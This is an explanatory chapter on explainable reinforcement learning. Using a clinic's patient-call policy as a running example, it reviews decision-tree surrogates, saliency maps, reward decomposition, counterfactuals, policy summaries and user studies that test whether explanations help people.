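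Neither measure shows that anybody understands the policy. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that people may find a larger tree clearer than a smaller one if it uses more familiar terms. Size and time help designers choose among candidate policies during development, but a designer who claims that nurses can follow the chosen policy has to test that claim with nurses.

Many researchers claim interpretability without measuring it. Tjoa and Guan (2023), in *Self reward design with fine-grained interpretability*, build small neural networks by hand so that each unit has a stated meaning, such as "food here". They call their methods "already the most interpretable system" and argue that no baseline exists for comparison. The design may well be readable, but they offer no evidence that anyone else can follow it or that the units keep their meanings after further training.

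Even the designers of a short policy can misread it. Xiong and colleagues say that their tiger moves up when it is below the antelope, but the condition they give tests only whether the tiger is in the lower part of the grid. As described, the rule could send the tiger up when the antelope is below it. A reader who relied on the summary instead of the rule would mispredict the policy in those cases.

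### Mistakes in rare situations

A surrogate policy can match the network almost everywhere and still make mistakes that the network does not. VIPER's tree for a simplified version of Pong had only 31 nodes and never lost in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to check every possible start and found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, though nobody could rule out that it made others.

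Pruning increases the danger, because it removes the branches that the policy uses least. Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each cut because some rarely used branches are crucial. But that check can miss serious mistakes that affect few people. Suppose the clinic's network has learned to phone patients who have just left hospital, even if they are engaged, and these patients make up one record in 200. A tree without that branch would still match the network in 99.5% of cases, and the average score would hardly change, but all the errors would affect people who had just left hospital. VIPER's weights help only if such patients appear in the records and the network's Q-values reflect how much the call matters to them. The clinic should list the groups for which mistakes would be most serious and test the tree on each of them separately.

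If the tree itself makes the decisions, people can find a mistake like this and correct it. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of their tree to handle the ball near the edge, and the checking program then proved that the new version never loses. It is worse if the clinic keeps the network in charge and gives nurses the tree as an explanation, because they would then read that an engaged patient just out of hospital will not get a call when she will.

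## Explaining the decisions of a policy that people cannot read

When a network makes the decisions and nurses read a tree that imitates it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method adds after training. Most other post-hoc methods are used to answer one question about the policy rather than to copy all of it. These answers can also be wrong, so an assessor has to check their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision.

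Which method to use depends on the question. If the clinic phones a lapsed patient, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Method | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What in my record mattered? | saliency map | your attendance |
| Which goal favoured the call? | reward decomposition | helping you return, at some cost in staff time |
| What would have changed the decision? | counterfactual | taking part last week |
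| How does the system usually behave? | policy summary | five typical cases |
| What is the decision based on? | examples from training data | three earlier patients like you |

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. Researchers developed these maps for image classifiers and now also use them for agents that play video games using images of the screen. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this for every patch. Other methods calculate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, or cover whole objects with the background colour.

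The same idea works for a patient's record. Under the fuller rule, nearby patients get a call when they have lapsed, and distant patients get one while they are engaged. Changing either attendance or distance reverses the decision for every patient. A map of the facts that can reverse the decision would therefore be accurate in highlighting both for everybody, including the patients who get no call, but nobody could learn the rule from it.

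Maps based on Q-values have a further problem, because a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. Changing a patient's record from lapsed to engaged raises the Q-value of calling by 18.44 points and the Q-value of waiting by 21.81, so most of the change is irrelevant to whether to call. An input that raised both values equally would look important without affecting the decision.

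*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps* warns of this ambiguity, and a method called SARFA reduces it. SARFA measures how much each input affects the Q-value of the chosen action and gives less weight to inputs that also affect the values of other actions (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *XRL-Bench*).

### Testing the stories people tell about saliency maps

In the Atari game Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A well-known tactic is to open a tunnel in the wall so that the ball can hit the top layers. Saliency maps of a trained agent can highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this interpretation and two others and found support for none of them.

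They first examined how researchers used the maps. Of the 90 papers they surveyed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims between them. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation for the behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

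Ordinary saliency methods alter pixels, which can produce a screen that never occurs in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead altered the game, using Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move objects and then draws a normal screen. They trained agents of one standard design on Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made three types of saliency map for each test.

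- **The tunnel in Breakout.** If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. The researchers moved the bricks sideways, and in some tests the ball and paddle too. The tunnel became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, so the brightness depended heavily on location.
- **The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's performance to different degrees, but the maps stayed similar. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was never above 0.27.
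- **The enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between distance and brightness for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

These results are stronger evidence against the stories than against the maps. The agent played worse when the score changed, so the map correctly marked the score as important, but it could not show how the agent used the score. The Breakout test also compared maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball. Tests on two games and one network design cannot rule out that some agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervention.

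### Testing faithfulness by intervention

The clinic can run the same kind of test on its explanations. Suppose it tells a patient: "We are phoning you because you missed last week's session, and a call often helps people return." The first half is a claim about the policy, which an assessor can test as follows:

1. Retrieve the patient's record and the version of the policy that made the decision.
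2. Change her attendance from "missed" to "took part", along with any fact that depends on it, such as the number of weeks since her last session.
3. Run the policy again. It should no longer recommend a call.
4. Restore the record and change facts that the explanation leaves out, such as her language. The policy should still recommend a call.
5. Repeat this for many patients, and count the failures separately for groups in which a mistake would be serious.

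Changing the dependent facts in step 2 is important because nobody can have taken part last week and also have had their last session five weeks ago, and a network might respond to such a record in any way. The second half of the explanation is a claim about patients, so changing records cannot test it. To test it, the clinic needs to compare patients who got a call with similar patients who did not.

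*XRL-Bench* provides automatic tests of explanations for agents' actions in six games. One test takes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important, replaces them with a standard value, such as zero, and checks how often the agent still chooses the same action. If the explanation is faithful, the action should often change. Another test replaces the inputs ranked least important, and the action should then rarely change. Two more tests disturb the inputs slightly instead of replacing them, and a fifth checks whether almost identical situations get almost identical explanations.

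A standard value can be misleading. In the clinic, zero weeks since the last session means the patient is engaged, so a test that substitutes zero would make a lapsed patient look engaged instead of removing information. Replacement values drawn from real records would be safer.

*XRL-Bench* also introduces TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent. It then uses SHAP, a method based on game theory, to divide credit for each of the trees' outputs among the inputs. An assessor should run the tests on the original network, because an explanation that is faithful to the trees could still be wrong about the network.

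*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps For Explaining Atari Agents* adds a check on whether a saliency map depends on what the agent has learned. If scrambling the network's parameters leaves the map unchanged, the map cannot be describing the trained policy. Later work has provided better ways to reject bad maps and to focus a map on one action, but any claim about the agent's strategy based on a highlighted region still needs its own test.

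### Reward decomposition

Saliency maps leave out the agent's objectives. Reward decomposition includes them by splitting the reward function into meaningful parts, such as health and cost, and learning a separate Q-value for each:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $c$ stands for one part of the reward. To explain why the agent chose action $a_1$ over $a_2$, one subtracts the Q-values part by part:

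$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c^{\pi}(s,a_1) - Q_c^{\pi}(s,a_2)$$

In the clinic, the health part is 10 points for each engaged week and the cost part is −2 for each call. Let $D_h$ and $D_k$ be the amounts by which being engaged is better than being lapsed on health and on cost, if the clinic phones only lapsed patients:

$$D_h = 10 + 0.36\,D_h = 15.63, \qquad D_k = 2 + 0.36\,D_k = 3.13$$

A call raises a lapsed patient's chance of being engaged next week by 0.3, or 0.27 after discounting. The call therefore gains $0.27 \times 15.63 = 4.22$ in health. On cost, the clinic loses 2 points now but saves $0.27 \times 3.13 = 0.84$ on later calls, for a net loss of 1.16. The same calculation for an engaged patient uses 0.09 instead of 0.27.

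| Calling instead of waiting | Health | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed patient | +4.22 | −1.16 | +3.06 |
| Engaged patient | +1.41 | −1.72 | −0.31 |

Few patients would want these numbers, but the clinic can turn each row into a sentence:

- **To a lapsed patient:** "We are phoning because you missed last week's session. We expect a call to help you come back, and we think that is worth the staff time."
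- **To an engaged patient:** "We did not phone because our records show that you took part last week. A call might have helped you a little, but we thought the benefit was too small to justify the staff time."

The second sentence is uncomfortable because it admits that the clinic withheld something useful to save money. But it is accurate, and a patient or nurse who disagrees now knows to question the price of a call.

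When a reward has many parts, the full list of gains and losses becomes hard to read. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes a "minimal sufficient explanation", which lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. It also lists the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show that each of those advantages is necessary. Suppose a call gains 3 points for health, 2 for patient satisfaction and 0.5 for better records, and loses 3.5 for cost and 0.5 for annoyance. Health and satisfaction together gain 5, which outweighs the total loss of 4. Cost alone outweighs either of them, so both are needed. The explanation can therefore leave out records and annoyance.

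The parts are accurate only if the agent learns them correctly. An older method, Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains each part as if that part alone determined all later decisions. In the clinic, the health part would be calculated as if everybody got a call every week from now on, and the cost part as if nobody did. For a lapsed patient, the gain in health would be calculated as 4.91 and the loss as 2.00. The agent would still phone the right patients, but both numbers in the explanation would be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the highest total Q-value. They prove that this gives the correct parts in the long run when the Q-values fit in a table.

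They also found that the older method could ruin the policy. In a small game with gold and treasure, an agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the value for gold was wrongly calculated as if the agent could collect gold later. In another task, the separate values revealed a training error, because some penalties had large positive values although they could only subtract points.

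The original method applies to agents that learn Q-values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to many actor-critic methods, which train one model to choose actions and another to estimate their value. Both versions require a reward with meaningful parts. SAHELI's reward is a single point for each engaged week, so it cannot be split. A reward based on people's overall judgements of a chatbot's answers has no obvious parts either.

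### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. A program can search for the smallest change to the state that leads to another action. If the state is an image, a second network can generate an altered version of it. Saulières reports that counterfactuals are still under-represented in research on explaining reinforcement learning, although they suit records made up of separate facts and come close to what European law requires.

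A counterfactual explanation can be true but give a person nothing she can act on. Under the fuller rule, the clinic does not phone distant patients who have lapsed. It could tell such a patient that it would have called if she lived nearby or had taken part last week, but moving house is difficult and she cannot change what she did last week. With the second explanation, the clinic would also be telling someone who has dropped out that it would have helped her if she had kept taking part.

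The clinic can spot this problem by asking what the patient could do after reading the explanation. It should limit the search to facts that she can change or dispute, such as a wrong address or a session missing from her record. If none of these would change the decision, it should tell her so and explain the decision with reward decomposition instead. In her case, a call would add 1.61 points for health and subtract 2.32 for cost. The clinic could say, "We expect calls to help less when people live far away, and we decided that the benefit did not justify the staff time." She can then challenge the estimate or the priority, or ask for a session by phone.

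### Policy summaries

A nurse who is about to work with the system may care less about one decision than about how it usually behaves. Watching it for weeks would take too long, and most of what she saw would be routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select short clips of the agent's most important decisions. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

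$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The method works like this:

1. Run the agent in simulation and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Keep a fixed number of the most important states, and replace the least important of them whenever a more important one turns up.
3. Save the steps just before and after each one, so that viewers can see the context.
4. Leave a gap between clips so that they do not overlap.

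Amir and Amir took five 40-step clips from 50 simulated games of a version of Pac-Man. People who watched these clips were better at choosing the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips.

In the clinic, these scores equal VIPER's weights, 3.06 for a lapsed patient and 0.31 for an engaged one, so all five clips would show lapsed patients. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. An engaged patient would then not need a higher score than a lapsed one to be included.

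Amir and Amir point out that terrible actions that no agent would consider can distort the measure. Suppose the clinic's system could also remove a patient from the programme, after which she would earn no more points. The importance of an engaged patient would jump to 56.25 and that of a lapsed patient to 47.50. The basic method would then show only engaged patients, although the policy had not changed and never removes anybody.

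The method may also miss states that people consider important if the agent is poorly trained, because it relies on the agent's own Q-values. An assessor should therefore add cases chosen by people, such as patients just out of hospital, and state how common each case is so that viewers do not mistake a rare event for typical behaviour.

### Examples from training data

Doctors often justify a treatment by pointing to similar patients who did well on it. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a policy that works in this way. For each action under consideration, it finds a small set of past cases and estimates the result as a weighted average of theirs:

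$$\hat{v}(a) = \sum_{c} w_c\,v_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the outcome of past case $c$, and the weights $w_c$ add up to 1. If three earlier patients had outcomes of 60, 40 and 30 points and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate would be 48 points. The policy picks the action with the best estimate.

The method also measures how far the present case lies from anything the past cases can represent, and rules out an action if the distance is too great. This would help the clinic, whose records contain very few calls to engaged patients. An honest explanation for such a patient might be that the clinic has too little experience to predict how a call would affect them.

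The policy uses these cases to make its decisions, so they are part of the mechanism rather than an explanation produced afterwards. But a neural network determines which cases count as similar, and a doctor may not see the resemblance. The past outcomes may also be misleading if, for example, doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already very ill. Patients' records are private, so the person affected may get only a rough description of the cases.

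### Explaining only the next action

Most of these methods explain a single decision. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* that such explanations leave people to work out the later consequences themselves. This may be reasonable in a familiar situation, but few patients know what usually follows a dose or a call.

One can recognise the problem by asking whether the explanation would be the same if the agent had different plans for next week. "You missed last week's session" would be. A better explanation shows what is likely to happen under each choice. For a lapsed patient, the chances of being engaged are:

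| Weeks from now | Phone now, then follow the policy | Skip this call, then follow the policy | Never phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 17% |
| 3 | 62% | 58% | 22% |
| 4 | 65% | 63% | 25% |

Skipping one call does most of its harm in the first two weeks, while never phoning does lasting harm. A single Q-value does not show this difference in timing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining an action in terms of the outcomes expected to follow it. Krajna and colleagues describe a method that simulates both the agent's policy and an alternative that the user proposes, then reports how the results differ.

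Sometimes the purpose of an action is to make a later one possible. A clinic might phone a patient today because a nurse can visit next week only if the patient agrees. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes such later actions in its explanations. Krajna and colleagues note that this method requires a correct diagram of causes and effects, which people had to draw by hand for that work.

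### Good explanations of a bad objective

An explanation can describe a decision faithfully and still make a bad objective sound sensible. Suppose again that the clinic counts a patient as engaged whenever she opens its app. Reward decomposition could show a gain of 4.22 in "health", although the number would measure only how often patients open the app.

A label that describes more than the formula measures is a warning sign. The clinic should call this part of the reward "weeks in which the patient opened the app" and compare it with something outside the reward, such as patients' health. If app use rises but health does not improve, the clinic needs a new reward function, and a different explanation method will not help. A saliency map or a counterfactual would be even less likely to reveal the fault, because neither shows the objective.

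Reward decomposition can at least show when the wrong part of the reward dominates an agent's choices. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with a large penalty for crashing and smaller shaping rewards to guide the learning. Near the landing pad, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one would expect the danger of crashing to matter most. The agents landed safely, so nobody would have noticed this from their results.

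### When explanations disagree

Different methods, or one method with different settings, can produce different explanations of the same decision. Many methods measure an input's importance by comparing the case with a reference case. For example, under the fuller rule, the clinic phones a nearby patient who has lapsed. Attendance explains the whole decision if the reference case is a nearby patient who took part, but distance explains all of it if the reference case is a distant patient who has lapsed. Both explanations are correct, so an organisation could pick whichever sounds better.

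An assessor can find disagreements between explanation methods by running several on the same decisions and checking whether they address the same question. If methods that address the same question still disagree, intervention tests can show which one better predicts the policy's behaviour. The organisation should choose its method and reference case before it sees the results, and publish both. If a decision depends on a combination of facts, it is better to state the combination, such as "We phone people who live nearby and missed last week's session", than to assign each fact a share of the credit.

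### Uncertainty and attitude to risk

Krajna and colleagues argue that a truthful explanation should not only forecast consequences but also account for people's attitudes to risk and the limits of what the system knows. Their main concern is that whoever provides the explanation may have an interest in misleading people. For example, a bank might refuse a loan because of illegally obtained information but give the customer a plausible explanation that fits everything she knows, so she would have no reason to go to court.

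Most reinforcement learning maximises an average, so it is neutral about risk. Suppose one dose gives every patient 6 points, while another gives half of them 13 and the other half nothing. An ordinary agent would choose the second because its average is higher, at 6.5, but many patients would prefer the first. An explanation that mentions only the average leaves out this trade-off, so it should also give the range of results and state that the system treats a gamble as equal to its average. The clinic's calls involve less risk, but patients might still want to know that 13% of those who lapse will not have returned even once after four weekly calls.

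Uncertainty in the system's estimates matters most when a small error could reverse the decision. The clinic estimates that a call raises an engaged patient's chance of staying engaged by 0.10. If the true figure were above about 0.12, calling her would be the better choice. Even after 100 calls to engaged patients, the usual margin of error would be about 0.06 either way, so the clinic could not tell whether the true figure was above that threshold. For a lapsed patient, the estimated effect is 0.30, well above the threshold of about 0.08 at which a call becomes worthwhile.

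The clinic can therefore give the lapsed patient a plain reason, but it should also tell the engaged patient, "We have phoned too few people in your position to be sure." Krajna and colleagues illustrate their proposal with route-finding problems and do not test it on users. Explanations that listed every uncertainty would probably be unreadable, so it seems sensible to include only those that could change the decision or what the person does next.

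## Testing whether explanations help people

An assessor can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a patient's record and running the policy again. But to learn whether a nurse or a patient can use the explanation, the assessor has to give it to them and watch what they do. Only 55 of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counts up to 2024 include a user study.

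### Choosing a task and a measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose 2017 classification Saulières summarises, distinguish tests with experts on a real task, tests with lay people, and tests without people. For the clinic, nurses could work through real call lists, members of the public could answer questions about invented patients, or a computer could score the explanations automatically. Each option is cheaper than the one before, but is a weaker guide to what will happen when nurses use the system.

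Many user studies ask participants only for their opinions, such as how well they understood. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings do not show whether an explanation works for a given purpose. They propose measuring what people do with it. For someone who is looking for faults in an agent, they list five measures:

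| Measure | Example in the clinic | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Will the system phone this patient? | People may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
| Identifying the goal | Does the system aim at attendance or at app use? | Researchers have to train an agent for each goal |
| Identifying the next sub-goal | Is the system trying to arrange a home visit? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
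| Finding a change that reverses the decision | What would have to differ in her record? | The smallest change can take a lot of computing to find |
| Time taken | How long does a nurse need per patient? | Times vary a lot for unrelated reasons |

A prediction test is pointless if the explanation contains the answer, as in "We are phoning you because you missed last week's session." The clinic could instead show nurses the explanations for some patients and ask them to predict what the system will do for others.

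Asking staff what a policy was trained to do is a good way to catch explanations that make a bad objective sound sensible. The clinic could train one policy to increase attendance and another to increase app use, then check whether staff who read the explanations can tell which is which.

A test of explanations has to measure whether they improve people's decisions. Gyevnar and Towers want explanations to be "actionable", which they define as able to affect or change what people do. This definition is too broad, because a persuasive false explanation also changes what people do.

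The test also needs a comparison group that does the same task without explanations. In an average week, two thirds of the clinic's patients are engaged, so someone who predicts "no call" for everybody is right 67% of the time. A nurse who knows the patients may reach 80% without any help. If nurses with explanations reach 85%, the explanations add 5 percentage points, a gain that can't be measured without the comparison group.

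### Four explanation methods for Ms. Pacman

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify the goals of agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman. The researchers trained four agents with different reward functions. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

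For each question, a participant saw a screen from the game and an explanation of what one agent would do there, then chose among the four goals. The study compared four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation
- a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, as a chart with a written summary
- a sentence that named the agent's next action
- a saliency map for that action, made with SARFA

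The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. They were native English speakers from North America and the UK and received £5 each. Every participant answered four questions for each method, which gave 400 answers per method. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding |
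|---|---|---|
| Video of similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, and usually between 21% and 29% of the time over 400 answers, so participants did no better than guessing with the next action or the saliency map. They rated the next action almost as highly as the video, although they did far worse with it, and rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second for accuracy. Using ratings alone would therefore have led to the wrong ranking of the methods.

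The reward forecast did well mainly because of one goal. About half the time, participants recognised the agent that tried to die, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were correct about 30% of the time. When shown the next action, participants did best on the agent that tried to survive, at 46.5%, but they also chose "survive" more often than any other answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent wants to stay alive. When shown the saliency map, participants most often chose a wrong answer for all four goals.

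Even with the video, participants often confused the agents. They identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they mistook the dot-eating agent for that one slightly more often than they identified the dot-eating agent correctly.

Many participants were confident without good reason. They were "confident" or "very confident" in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, reports a correlation of only 0.159 between participants' average confidence and their accuracy. Differences in confidence therefore account for less than 3% of the differences in accuracy.

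The 39 participants with prior experience of AI did no better than the others, answering correctly 33.0% of the time against 36.2%. Participants took about half as long on the last question as on the first but were no more accurate, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were right.

### What a video game can and cannot show

A game is useful for this kind of test because the researchers wrote the reward functions and so know the right answer, whereas nobody can look up the "correct" explanation of a medical decision. The study is good evidence that lay people cannot read an agent's goal from a SARFA map of a single screen, and that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance.

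The study is weaker evidence that the video works as an explanation, because it had no group without explanations. The video shows the agent playing, so participants might have done just as well with a randomly chosen clip. Towers had also developed the two methods that came out best, and the task suited them because both describe what the agent will do over many steps, while the saliency map and the next action concern a single decision. The study did not test other kinds of question, such as a nurse asking which facts in a record affected today's decision.

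Some participants said the instructions confused them, and others complained that taking the named action would have meant running into a wall. The researchers checked that people understood the task at the start, but not whether they were still paying attention later. These problems probably lowered the scores.

The results may not carry over to nurses. A nurse would see the same kind of explanation every week, find out what happened to her patients, and know things about them that are not in the record. She might do much better than someone who answers 16 questions in about 14 minutes. But she would have less time for each patient, and she might stop reading the explanations after a month.

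### Studies in which explanations helped

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested whether people could identify a faulty agent in the game Space Invaders. They trained one agent normally and another without letting it see its own ship. The two agents scored about the same, and people could not tell them apart by watching them play.

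The study had 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. Everyone played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction. After a guided tutorial, they studied ten screens for each agent and answered again. Half saw counterfactual images, which were altered versions of these screens, and the other half saw real screens from earlier games in which the agent had acted differently.

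Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* that the counterfactual images raised the share of people who correctly identified the flawed agent from 57% to 90%, or from 17 to 27 people in a group of 30. The gain is large, but the conditions were favourable. Olson and colleagues chose this flaw partly because people found it hard to detect without counterfactuals, and they adjusted the image generator for the flawed agent to make its changes easier to see. The participants had also spent more time thinking about the agents by the time they answered again, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

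Most of these images were probably false as counterfactuals. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (*GANterfactual-RL*, 2023) gave images made with Olson's method to the same two agents, and the agents took the intended action less than a fifth of the time. Huber and colleagues think the images still helped because the method leaves objects unchanged if they do not affect the agent's choice, so a ship that never changed was a clue that the agent could not see it. An explanation can therefore help people with one task and still answer another question wrongly. A clinic would do harm if it told patients what would have changed its decision and was wrong four times in five.

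Huber and colleagues also ran their own study, which did include a group without explanations. Participants saw five important screens for each of three Pacman agents and had to name the object that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Out of a maximum of 3, the average score was 0.80 without explanations, 1.18 with images made by Olson's method, and 1.65 with those made by Huber's newer method.

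The groups were not quite comparable by the end. Each started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the group with the newer images and nobody from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was ignoring the explanations, which could only apply to people who were shown them. The exclusions could therefore have left more careful participants in the group with explanations. This does not seem to account for the result, though, because the average for the newer images would still have been 1.27 if all seven had scored zero.

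Understanding the strategies did not help participants choose which of two agents would score more points or survive longer, and the groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowing the game well enough to judge which strategy suits which aim. People with explanations were no more satisfied than people without them, and those who saw images made by Olson's method were less satisfied, at 3.20 out of 5 against 3.77.

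### Why the results differ

Participants did well when the explanation contained the answer to their question in a form they could recognise. They could tell from the unchanged ship what the flawed agent could not see, and from the negative numbers which agent tried to die. They did badly when they had to infer a long-term goal from a single action, which supports Krajna and colleagues' objection to explaining only the next action.

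Huber and colleagues cite two other studies that fit this pattern. In one, adding saliency maps to a set of important screens gave no further benefit. In the other, reward decomposition, which shows the agent's objectives directly, helped people reach 60% of the maximum score on a similar task.

The successful study of the flawed agent also differed from the Ms. Pacman study in other ways. Participants saw 20 examples before answering, had a person explain the method to them, and compared two agents and chose one instead of choosing among four goals. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A clinic can still copy them easily. It could train its nurses by showing them 20 patients for whom the old and new policies make different decisions, with an explanation of each.

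Participants' knowledge of the setting also affects how much an explanation helps them. A nurse who learns that the system is designed to maximise attendance can judge whether this is good for a particular patient, but a lay participant lacks the knowledge to do so. A test on lay people may therefore underestimate how much an explanation would help experts.

### Can the explanation help repair a broken agent?

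In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed a benchmark called EvalXRL, which would score explanation methods by whether they help someone fix a faulty agent. It is a design without results so far. The researchers would break an agent on purpose, for example by making it too short-sighted or by adding an error to one of its sensors. A language model that writes code would then try to repair the agent with the help of one explanation method, which it could use as often as its budget allows. The score is

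$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P$ is the agent's performance after the repair, before the repair, and without the fault. The benchmark limits the score to between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone at the clinic enters a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.9. The agent then phones nobody, and 333 of 1,000 patients are engaged in an average week instead of 667. If a partial repair raises that number to 600, the score is $(600 - 333)/(667 - 333) = 0.8$.

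The language model might have managed much of this by reading the code. Rachum and colleagues therefore subtract its score without an explanation method from its score with one. If it scores 0.8 with the explanation and 0.7 without, the explanation gets credit for only 0.1. They also plan to test a model that receives a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in repairing the fault rather than finding its cause.

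They expect some methods to help with some faults and be useless for others, which would make any single ranking unfair. They also expect at least one method to make repairs worse. For example, a saliency map might correctly show that the clinic's agent responds to attendance but distract people from the discount factor. A limit of 0 would hide such harm, so they will also report scores without the limits.

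Repairing an agent is a demanding test of understanding, and much cheaper to run with a language model than with people. But the task may be too easy. A capable model with full access to the code could find a discount factor of 0.3 at once, in which case the explanations would add nothing. Results may also differ between language models and people, who read charts and pictures differently. Rachum and colleagues plan a comparison with about a dozen people, and until then regard the benchmark as a filter for methods rather than a replacement for user studies. Even a perfect score would show only that a method helps developers, and would leave open whether it helps a patient understand why she got no call.

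### A test the clinic could run

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether explanations help nurses catch mistakes. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the task.** Each question shows the records and appointment notes of four patients, along with the system's recommendations. One recommendation is wrong, and the nurse has to find it. Guessing gives 25%.
2. **Recruit the people who will rely on the explanations.** Here these are nurses. Patients need a separate test with their own task, such as spotting an error in their own record.
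3. **Assign nurses at random to work with or without explanations.** Both groups see the same cases and have the same time and training for the task.
4. **Decide in advance** what the main measure is, how many nurses to recruit and when to exclude someone. The rules for exclusion must work the same way in both groups.
5. **Record answers, times and confidence, and ask for opinions afterwards.** Wrong answers given with high confidence deserve their own count, because those are the mistakes nobody will check.
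6. **Report the difference between the groups with its margin of error**, and look separately at patients for whom a mistake would be serious.
7. **Repeat the test** when the policy or the form of the explanations changes significantly.

The number of nurses depends on how small an improvement the clinic wants to detect. Suppose it wants to tell 35% accuracy with explanations from 25% without them. By the usual standard, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and only a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. These requirements correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of answers per group:

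$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.75\,]}{(0.35 - 0.25)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.415}{0.01} \approx 326$$

If each nurse answered one question, the clinic would need 326 nurses in each group. It can ask each nurse several questions, but ten answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of ten people, since some people are better at the task than others. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the spread of scores for the video implies a correlation of about 0.12 between two answers from the same person. If each nurse answers $k$ questions, the clinic needs $1 + 0.12\,(k - 1)$ times as many answers in total.

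| Questions per nurse | Nurses per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 326 |
| 4 | 111 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 20 | 54 |

Ten questions per nurse is a reasonable compromise. The clinic then needs 136 nurses in all, plus a few more in case some drop out. Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed only 28 people per group, but they assumed a larger effect. With 28 nurses per group and ten questions each, the clinic would fail more than half the time to detect a real improvement from 25% to 35%.

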